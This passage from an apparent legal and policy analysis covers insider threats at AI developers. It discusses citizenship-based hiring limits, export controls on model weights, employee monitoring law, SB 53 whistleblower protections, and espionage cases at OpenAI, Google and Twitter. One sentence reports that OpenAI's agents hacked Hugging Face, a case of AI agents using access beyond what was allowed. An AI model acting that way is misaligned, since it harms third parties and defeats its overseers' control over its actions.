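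An agency could instead adopt the Defense Department's approach for cloud systems, which also allows "U.S. persons". In export law, that category includes permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, so this approach would not exclude anyone section 1324b protects.

The exception also covers only the jobs for which the contract requires citizenship. If the 300-person valve company's contract required citizenship to use the system that holds its drawings, the company could apply the rule to the forty people who use that system, but it could not cite the contract to reject a refugee for a job in the accounts department. A developer that builds a model for a defense agency might need citizens for that project, but the contract would not justify a citizens-only rule for work on its commercial models.

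A developer with no government contract has no exception to rely on, because following NIST's catalog voluntarily doesn't make it a legal requirement. The Justice Department lists hiring only citizens "without a legal requirement to do so" as another example of potential discrimination.

Such policies can also hurt US citizens. The Justice Department's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* describes a staffing company that told a naturalized citizen a job was open only to citizens, although nothing required that restriction. According to her complaint, the company withdrew its offer after she showed her naturalization certificate. She received $5,600 in back pay.

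### Export licenses for foreign staff

Export controls can apply to technology even when it never leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled technical data to an engineer who is a foreign national, the law can treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, and the company may need a license. The State Department licenses military items, and the Commerce Department licenses most other controlled items.

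The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that the export rules contain no hiring requirements, and rejects the conclusion employers have often drawn that they should hire only citizens for such jobs. US persons can work with controlled items without a license, and employers can apply for authorization for everyone else. The department expects employers to allow reasonable time to get a license, according to JD Supra.

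The department recommends that employers check whether someone is a US person only if the job involves controlled items, and that they tell the person why. It also advises them to keep this check separate from the form that verifies permission to work. Employees may choose which documents to show for that form, and an employer that demands a passport can break the law even if it was only trying to comply with export rules.

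General Motors, for example, settled with the Justice Department in 2023 over its treatment of noncitizens during export checks. The settlement was for $365,000, according to Reed Smith.

### The SpaceX case

The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 the company discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying, and refused to hire or consider them. SpaceX had claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents.

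SpaceX denied wrongdoing and said export laws put "strict limitations on who it can employ", according to Fox Business' *DOJ seeks to drop immigration case against Musk's SpaceX*. Elon Musk, its chief executive, complained that it couldn't even hire Canadians. But the suit concerned refugees and people with asylum, who can work with controlled technology without a license. Canadians without a green card are generally not US persons, so their position is different.

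SpaceX sued in Texas to stop the administrative case, and a federal court there halted it in November 2023 (JURIST, *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX*, 2023). In February 2025, the new administration's Justice Department asked to drop the case permanently. The administrative judge agreed on February 24, and the Texas court then dismissed SpaceX's suit as moot (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*). Musk was then an ally of the president and had a key role in the administration's cost-cutting effort.

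No judge decided whether SpaceX had broken the law, so other employers can't treat the outcome as approval of its hiring policy. The department still applies its view of export law to other companies. In January 2026, a staffing company agreed to train its staff with the department's fact sheet on export controls, and in March a manufacturer agreed to correct its incomplete description of who counts as a US person.

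### Are model weights export-controlled?

As of December 2026, no export classification specifically covers model weights. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, created one, ECCN 4E091, for certain advanced models. In May 2025, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule removed the classification on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's text of the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the government never enforced the old one.

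A developer therefore can't cite an export control on weights as a reason to exclude foreign staff. Other work may still require licenses. For example, a developer that designs its own advanced chips may need authorization before it shares some of the technology with a foreign engineer. Even then, the remedy is to get a license for that engineer and that work.

### Should AI companies exclude foreign nationals?

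The law could change, and some people think it should. The best case for exclusion is that a foreign government can pressure even a loyal employee by threatening the jobs, pensions or freedom of parents who live under its rule. That pressure could begin years after the employee was hired. In a June 2026 letter about national laboratories, Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

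If someone copies a model's weights to a foreign server, the developer can't get them back. The US government generally gives security clearances only to citizens, and supporters of exclusion can argue that weights as valuable as classified information shouldn't have weaker protection.

Recent events have strengthened this case politically. The Attorney General stressed the nationality of a Saudi engineer charged in October (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

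Opponents can point out that Aldrich Ames, Ana Montes and Jim Nicholson were all Americans who spied on their own country. These cases show that a citizens-only company could still have spies, but not how many. Herbig studied only Americans who spied, so her data can't show whether foreign nationals are more likely to do it. Her finding that coercion has nearly disappeared as a main motive may not hold for foreign nationals either, since foreign governments have more power over their own citizens than over most Americans.

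A calculation with invented numbers shows how much exclusion might achieve. Suppose that the earlier company, with 2,000 staff and two recruited insiders, employs 200 citizens of a country with an aggressive intelligence service, and that each of them is five times as likely to be an insider as an employee outside the group. On average, the 200 would include 0.7 of the two insiders. If the company dismissed them all, it would lose about 199 honest people and still have 1.3 insiders. If each of the 200 were instead twenty times as likely to be an insider, the group would include 1.4 of the two, and more than 99% of the people dismissed would still be honest.

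Even this overstates the benefit if the foreign intelligence service adapts, because it would then have more reason to approach the remaining 1,800 employees, including citizens with debts or grievances. A short access list, by contrast, works regardless of employees' citizenship.

#### The loss of talent

An exclusion rule would remove a large part of AI companies' workforce. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top researchers working at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures are several years old, and a first degree is only a rough guide to where someone is from. Some of these researchers have since become US citizens. AI developers generally don't publish the citizenship of their staff, so outsiders can't tell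 how many people such a rule would remove.

Researchers who lose their jobs also take their knowledge with them, possibly to a competitor abroad. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist sympathies. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile program. He might have returned anyway, but his treatment in the United States made that decision much easier.

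The unfairness is also a practical problem. Staff who expect suspicion because of their passport have less reason to tell the company that someone has threatened their family, and such a report is probably the company's best chance of learning about coercion in time.

I think the answer depends mainly on how much more often foreign intelligence services succeed in recruiting their own citizens, and how easily they could recruit someone else instead. Both are unknown.

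#### Proposals in 2026

Senators Cotton and Lee want the Energy Department to restrict Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories. Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits to the labs in the 2025 fiscal year, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). The senators have introduced the GATE Act, which would limit access to the labs by people from adversary countries but does not cover private AI companies.

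IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reports that two senators introduced a bipartisan package of four bills in August to tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and protect American technology from espionage. The administration has mostly acted through immigration policy. In September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation adding a $100,000 charge to H-1B petitions, according to HR Dive. The stated purpose was to prevent abuses and protect American workers, and the charge raised the cost of hiring from abroad whether or not the applicant came from a country of concern.

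If Congress required AI developers to limit certain jobs to citizens, the exception in section 1324b would let them do so, which the law now generally forbids. Until then, they need a screening method that complies with the existing rules.

### Asking everyone the same questions

A company can ask everyone with sensitive access about their ties and conflicts of interest. The EEOC's *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Security/Background Checks for Certain Religious or Ethnic Groups* allows an employer to apply the same checks to members of an ethnic or religious group that it applies to everyone else, but not to subject only that group to heightened checks. For people who can copy model weights, the questions might be:

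- Do you receive money, research funding or gifts from a foreign government, or from an organization it controls?
- Do you hold a post or title from a foreign government, or belong to one of its talent recruitment programs?
- Do you owe a foreign government any service, such as a period of work in return for a scholarship?
- Does a close relative hold a senior government post, or work for the military or an intelligence service, in another country?
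- Has anyone outside the company offered to pay you for information about your work?

The company should ask an engineer from Ohio and one from Shanghai these same questions and judge their answers by the same standard. It can probably give more weight to a stipend from a hostile government than to one from a close ally, because the concern is who is paying, but it should do so for every employee, wherever they were born.

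A company can reasonably require an employee to give up a foreign stipend as a condition of access, but employees cannot give up their relatives. Questions about relatives will also affect immigrants more than other staff, which could lead to a disparate-impact claim. The company should therefore ask only whether a relative holds an official post, and if the answer is yes, discuss possible pressure with the employee rather than automatically remove them. It could tell the employee whom to call if someone threatens the family, and require a second person's approval for copying the weights, as it should for everyone on the team.

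A company could conveniently ask about foreign ties in the access agreements in the draft of Revision 3 (03.09.03E), because people sign them again at set intervals. It could adopt that requirement voluntarily without the legal risk of the citizenship rule. An honest employee with a new foreign tie would then have a routine occasion to mention it, which a one-time passport check does not provide.

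## May a company monitor staff and cut off access on suspicion?

A private US employer may generally monitor the devices and accounts it gives its staff, and may restrict someone's access before proving its suspicions. The law limits how the employer gathers information and forbids acting on it for some reasons, but seldom requires the suspicions to be correct.

Suppose security software at a California AI developer flags an email from an engineer who can copy model weights. The engineer sent a document about gaps in the company's security to an outside address. The recipient might be a foreign intelligence service, a friend at a competitor, a safety researcher or the state attorney general. The email is adverse information under almost any definition, but if it went to the attorney general, the law may forbid the company from punishing the engineer for sending it.

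### Reading work messages

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to intercept other people's communications without permission. Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* lists penalties of up to five years in prison and, for organizations, fines of up to $500,000. Victims can also sue. Employers rely on three exceptions, which the legal handbook chapter *Miscellaneous Privacy Protections* sets out:

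- One party to the communication has consented.
- The employer monitors in the normal course of business. In a 2000 case, a federal appeals court allowed an alarm company to record its phone lines around the clock.
- The employer provides the communications service. Justice Department's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* explains that providers may intercept messages when this is necessary to protect their rights or property.

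Consent is usually the easiest to prove, because the company can have everyone sign a monitoring policy. The policy should name every kind of device and account. *Toward a Cohesive Interpretation of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2021) begins with an invented city that has a written policy on computers. A supervisor extends the policy to pagers only in spoken remarks, and the city then wants to read its firefighters' texts. An AI developer could create the same doubt about consent by leaving its chat app or internal AI assistant out of the policy.

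California is stricter about recording. Everyone in a confidential conversation has to consent, so the engineer's signed consent doesn't cover the person at the other end of a call.

Another part of the 1986 act, the Stored Communications Act, protects messages in storage but exempts the company that provides the service. The developer can therefore search its own mail server for the twelve-page document, but it can't log in to the engineer's private email to look for a reply. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a federal court in New York held that an employer broke the law by opening a former employee's personal email with a password saved on a work computer.

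### Notice, and decisions by software

New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. Connecticut makes an exception if an employer has reasonable grounds to suspect illegal conduct and if monitoring may produce evidence of it.

California's main privacy law has covered employees of larger companies since 2023. An employer must tell staff what data it collects and why, and staff can ask for a copy of that data. A suspected insider could ask in order to find out what the company knows. The company could probably withhold its investigation file under exceptions for legal claims and cooperation with law enforcement, but it may have more difficulty withholding ordinary activity logs.

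The state's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions, and employers must comply by January 2027. The rules apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in a decision such as a suspension or dismissal. The employer must give notice beforehand and usually offer a way to opt out or appeal to a person. The rules don't apply if a manager who understands the software's output reviews it with other evidence and has the authority to decide differently. A developer that lets software close accounts should therefore have a person review each closure promptly, especially if the engineer can't work without the accounts.

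### Personal phones and life outside work

California employers generally can't ask staff to hand over personal social media, which the law defines to include texts and private email. They can ask for material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. So the developer couldn't inspect every engineer's phone once a year as rescreening, but it could ask this engineer for messages to the person who received the document.

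Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of three safety researchers before firing them, and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. A spy would use disappearing messages, but so do many people who simply like privacy, so this is weak evidence of wrongdoing on its own.

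California law also bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which the state's Supreme Court has read to include supporting a cause. An engineer can march for a halt to AI development on a day off, and the company shouldn't add the march to a risk score. Federal labor law protects most nonsupervisory staff who act together over pay or working conditions, and employers may not spy on their organizing. It is doubtful whether a complaint about AI's danger to the public counts as one about working conditions.

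### Restricting access before the facts are clear

Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Since the company could dismiss the engineer, it can also close the engineer's accounts while it investigates. Continuing to pay the engineer reduces the harm and therefore the likely damages in a lawsuit. An unpaid suspension is riskier because docking part of a week's pay can undermine the company's claim that a salaried engineer is exempt from overtime.

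Discrimination law still applies when pay stays the same. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker challenging a transfer as discriminatory has to show only "some harm", not significant harm. If the developer moves an engineer born in Shanghai off the weights team for sending the email, but only warns one born in Ohio who did the same, the first engineer has a plausible claim.

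The company can also be liable for what it tells people. California protects statements that an employer makes without malice to people with a legitimate interest, such as the administrator who has to close the accounts. Telling the whole team that the engineer is a suspected spy could be defamation. Colleagues need to know only that the engineer's access is on hold.

The ban on retaliation is the hardest limit to manage, because the company may not know that someone has made a report. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), from a California legal publisher, lists a move to an undesirable role as a form of retaliation, alongside dismissal and pay cuts. A written rule that pauses access after any unapproved transfer of a security document would help the company show that it treats everyone alike. But if the transfer was a protected report, pausing access would punish the employee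 for legally protected conduct. The developer should therefore try to identify the recipient before it goes beyond a brief pause.

### Telling the FBI or the next employer

A company may tell the FBI about a suspected theft without the employee's consent. Outside cleared work and some regulated industries, it generally has no duty to do so. The Stored Communications Act's limits on voluntary disclosure apply to services offered to the public, not to a company's internal mail system.

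If the engineer also discussed the document with the AI developer's public chatbot from a personal account, the developer holds that conversation as a provider to a customer. Courts haven't settled how the act applies to chatbots, so a careful company would ask for a warrant unless an exception clearly applied, such as protecting its own property.

Companies may also hesitate to involve the FBI because a prosecution may become public, and because agents may want a suspect to keep working while they gather evidence, even if the company wants to close the accounts immediately. Still, the company's records can be very useful to prosecutors. In October 2026, they charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that the court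 filing describes what Alfozan searched for with an AI tool for employees, including documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. Normally only the employer would have a record of such searches.

Warning another employer is harder. California protects a former employer that answers a prospective employer's question without malice and on credible evidence. A former employer that misrepresents the facts to keep someone from getting a job commits a misdemeanor and may owe triple damages. Many companies avoid the risk by confirming only job titles and dates. Companies also can't pass on a report that outside investigators prepared under the misconduct exception in the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

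An engineer who leaves one AI developer under suspicion could therefore start at another the next month. AI developers have no regulator to set up a shared record of access denials like the nuclear industry's, and a private list would bring defamation and antitrust suits.

### When adverse information includes dissent

The Defense Department counts violations of company policy as adverse information, so its definition covers an engineer who breaks a confidentiality rule to warn somebody as well as one who does it for money. Screening for loyalty, as NIST suggests, carries a similar danger, because a company could easily treat disagreement with its executives as disloyalty, whereas in a clearance decision loyalty mainly concerns allegiance to the United States.

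That would hurt security as well as staff. Five people in AsiaOne's story said OpenAI employees had warned top leaders and the board about lax security, in some cases before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some of them came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and nation-states. People who complain like this may look disgruntled in a personnel file, but they may also be the first to notice a gap that a recruited insider could use.

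#### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though it wasn't clear what information.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives Aschenbrenner's account. He wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithms, and shared it with colleagues and some leaders. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to at least two board members, and human resources gave him an official warning.

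The alleged leak was a document about safety and security that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on the dispute, says he shared it about six months before he was fired. Aschenbrenner says he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at the time. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for AGI, or human-level AI, by 2027 or 2028, which he says was already public. He also says a lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and that OpenAI told him it fired him rather than warning him because of the security memo.

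OpenAI didn't respond to Transformer, but it said publicly in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure. In both accounts he shared a document outside the company, but they differ on whether it was sensitive and whether the memo affected the punishment. No court has examined the evidence, and the only public account of what OpenAI told Aschenbrenner when it fired him is his own.

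#### Three dismissals in 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), the company said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. All three had recently posted about AI risk. Three weeks before the news, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

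According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate a security incident. In a joint letter, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs, which the researchers deny.

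The timing fits retaliation, but it also fits an ordinary leak investigation, since at least two of the researchers worked with outside groups as part of their jobs. The dispute shows why a company should put in writing who may share what with an approved outsider before any sharing starts.

### What California's whistleblower law protects

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers developers of the most computationally expensive models. Its whistleblower section, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces, bars any contract or policy that prevents a "covered employee" from making certain reports, and any retaliation for making them. The protection depends on who receives the report:

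| Recipient | Does section 1107.1 protect the report? |
| --- | --- |
| The attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| The employee's manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Yes |
| A member of the board | Unclear, though a director arguably has authority over every employee |
| An outside safety group or a journalist | No |

The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

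A complaint about weak security for model weights might not qualify, because a theft alone wouldn't cause harm on that scale. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. If the engineer's document showed that the company was violating its framework, a report to the attorney general would have much stronger protection.

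The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the act, but only covered employees are protected when they report dangers that break no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though it is unclear exactly who that includes. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that legislators removed contractors from the protections.

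An employee who sues has to show that the protected report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and has to consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff. If this law had applied in 2024, and a court had accepted Aschenbrenner's account and treated his memo as a protected report, OpenAI would have struggled to meet that standard of proof.

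Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This gives employees a safer way to reach the board than emailing a director, but a report could take three months to get there, which is a long time if someone is stealing weights.

The ban on restrictive contracts responds to an old criticism of the industry. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the new ban applies only to agreements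 that stop covered employees from making a disclosure. Federal trade-secret law separately protects people who give secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

#### Should the law protect reports to outside groups?

In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says he knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups. He thinks the law probably shouldn't protect them. A broad protection would be easy to abuse, because anyone can claim to run a safety group, including a foreign intelligence service that wants a researcher's documents.

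But outside experts may understand a technical danger better than a government office does, and developers increasingly invite them in. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A possible compromise would protect reports made to a short list of approved evaluators who accept confidentiality rules.

### What can an accused employee do?

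An ordinary at-will employee generally has no right to the written reasons, hearing and appeal that a cleared contractor's employee gets. The employee can sue afterwards, but has to show that the employer's reason was illegal, and an employer's honest mistake usually isn't. Many employees have also agreed to take disputes to private arbitration. Union contracts often require just cause for dismissal, but few AI researchers have one.

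The clearance process is an incomplete model for employers because the government can suspend a clearance while the case continues. The employee gets a real opportunity to answer but may be away from the work for months.

European employers have less freedom. Under EU privacy law, monitoring must be necessary and proportionate, so a company should normally prefer narrow access alerts to reading everyone's messages. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account, partly because the national courts hadn't checked whether he knew how far the monitoring went. In Germany, a staff-elected works council has a say over any system that can monitor behavior or performance, and the employer must consult it before each dismissal. A developer therefore couldn't simply use its California monitoring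 software in a Munich office.

### Safeguards a company could add

The company should first define adverse information in writing. The definition could list unexplained foreign payments, copying files without a work reason, and unapproved transfers of sensitive documents. It should exclude criticism of the company, lawful political activity, and legally protected reports. The engineer's email would trigger a review under this definition, but the opinions in it would not count against the engineer.

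One person from security and one from outside the engineer's management chain should jointly decide on any restriction that lasts more than a day. Neither should be someone the engineer has criticized. If copying is under way, one security officer should be able to close the accounts at once, and the second person should review the decision the next morning.

A time limit keeps a temporary suspension of access from becoming a punishment by default. The company might allow ten working days for the review and require written reasons for each extension. Espionage inquiries can take far longer, so reaching the limit should not force the company to restore access.

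The engineer should also learn the reason for the restriction and have a chance to reply. This could warn a real spy, but a warning does much less harm once the company has closed the accounts and preserved the logs. The company can delay the explanation if the FBI asks it to. A reply can also end the matter quickly, for instance by showing that the outside address belongs to an evaluator the engineer's manager had approved.

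If the concern proves unfounded, the company should restore access the same day, tell everyone who knew about the restriction, and correct the personnel file. Some cases will remain unresolved because the engineer can't prove who read the document and the company can't prove a theft. It may then be reasonable to keep the engineer away from the weights, but the company should offer equivalent work at the same pay, since the engineer may have done nothing wrong.

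## What would the two requirements change at an AI developer?

Neither requirement applies to a model that an AI developer trained for its own business, because the weights are not CUI. A contract to build a model for the Defense Department could require the company to meet 3.9.2e, but its commercial model might be far more capable and not be covered, even if the same engineers worked on both.

A large developer could still commit itself to the two requirements by writing them into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, and ignoring them could then violate state law.

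We can judge whether that would be worth doing partly by asking what the requirements would have changed in real cases. Few cases at AI and chip companies are public, and all of them were discovered, so they are weak evidence about insiders who go undetected.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room. It was hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, and his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character for him".

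The table lists prosecutors' allegations, as reported in the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The last column is an inference about who held the information at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Allegation | Who could have known |
| --- | --- | --- |
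| August 17 to September 16 | Alfozan asked an internal tool where executives and outside partners met, and which meetings one room had that day | OpenAI, from the tool's logs |
| September 24 to 30 | A chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build, hide and encrypt a recorder | The chatbot's provider |
| About September 28 | He installed the device in a room he had no authority to use | OpenAI, from camera footage |
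| October 5 | He looked behind the television, and left a bag containing a similar device in another room | OpenAI, which by then was investigating |

#### Screening

Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years, attended MIT and Berkeley, and become a permanent resident in 2020, according to his lawyers. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 after about a decade in Bay Area technology jobs (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). Nothing in the public account suggests that a criminal-records search or a degree check would have raised a concern. As a permanent resident, he would have met a rule limiting access to US persons. A citizens-only rule would have excluded him, though perhaps not for much longer, since he had a naturalization interview scheduled for November.

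Questions about foreign ties might have turned up more. Alfozan is a venture partner in a Saudi venture capital firm that lists a Saudi prince as a fellow partner, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Nobody has accused the prince of anything. If Alfozan already held this role while he worked at OpenAI, a yearly declaration of outside work would have covered it.

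Prosecutors also say an unnamed member of the royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and that he replied he wouldn't leave until his OpenAI stock had vested. On its own, this is a job offer, and AI engineers get many job offers.

#### Adverse information and access

The searches began six weeks before the device was installed. One question about a meeting room is normal, but a month of questions about where executives meet is odder when the engineer asking had no part in those meetings. OpenAI would have had to look for that pattern to notice it, and requirement 3.9.2e would not have obliged it to look.

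Closing his accounts would have done little about the microphone. Cameras recorded him entering the room without permission, so a lock that kept out people without permission would have helped more. Account limits might have protected documents, since prosecutors say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

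The discovery on September 30 may also have come late. Prosecutors say his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI conversations from throughout September. If that is right, and the device behind the television was installed around September 28, most of those recordings came from something else.

#### What has happened since

Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail on October 19. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his entire bond, which the judge compared to a blank check. On November 24, Tse released him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan is to pay half, and three longtime friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

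Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished. Jury selection begins on January 20.

A recorder found in a bag with an engineer's wallet and ID is enough reason for an employer to close the engineer's accounts the same hour, whoever the recordings were for. Requirement 3.9.2e fits this situation well because it calls for protection while the facts are still in dispute.

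### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to trial evidence summarized in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers between May 2022 and April 2023 by uploading them to his personal Google Cloud account. Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023, he was setting up his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

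A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

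On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release, and about $189,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

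A check in 2019 could not have found Ding's plan, which apparently didn't exist yet, and criminal and credit checks in 2022 would probably have been clean too. A yearly declaration of outside work would have required Ding, a Google engineer, to disclose that he was running another AI company. He kept his roles secret, so he would probably have lied on the form. But a search of company registers might have contradicted him, and Google could have acted on the false answer without proving anything about China.

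The earliest adverse information was in Google's own systems, because the files went from its network to an account on its cloud service. Suppose he uploaded pages at a steady rate for twelve months. If Google had noticed after one month and cut off his access, it would have prevented about nine-tenths of the uploads. If it had waited for a declaration in January 2023, it would have prevented about a third. By December 2023, limiting his access could no longer protect those pages.

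The acquittal matters for how a company defines adverse information. A definition limited to dealings with foreign governments might not have covered Ding, whose known dealings in 2022 were with a start-up.

### Two employees at Twitter

In the clearest case of a foreign government recruiting staff at a private technology company, the Justice Department alleged that Saudi officials persuaded two Twitter employees between November 2014 and May 2015 to look up the email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses of people who had criticized the Saudi government. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed media partnerships, and Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of failing to register as a Saudi agent and other offenses, according to Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter* (2023).

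Screening by citizenship would have missed Abouammo. Narrower access would have worked against both men, because managing media partnerships doesn't require the phone numbers of anonymous critics. Twitter could have let only a small support team open those fields and made them record a reason each time.

### Applicants with false names

Anthropic told investors in its share-offering filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors might pressure staff after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

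Requirement 3.9.1e adds little protection against an applicant using a false name, because the baseline already calls for a check before access. The quality of that check matters more. A company can meet the applicant in person, compare their face with their identity documents, and call a former employer on a number it found itself. It can also keep new hires away from model weights for their first three months, which gives slow replies to its checks time to arrive. Repeat checks would help in one case: if a company hired one person for a remote job and someone else now does the work, an annual in-person meeting would reveal the switch.

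### When the person approached is the chief executive

Jensen Huang, a cofounder of the chip company Nvidia, lost his job as chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) summarizes press reports that officials believe China's Ministry of State Security recruited her and that she passed information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but doesn't think the affair compromised company secrets or national security.

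No hiring check applies to a founder, and a credit report on a billionaire would be pointless. The relevant fact was a relationship, which only a reporting rule would have covered. The US intelligence community had raised alarms about that relationship, so adverse information existed. But 3.9.2e would have helped only if the information had reached the company and someone there had been willing to limit the founder's access.

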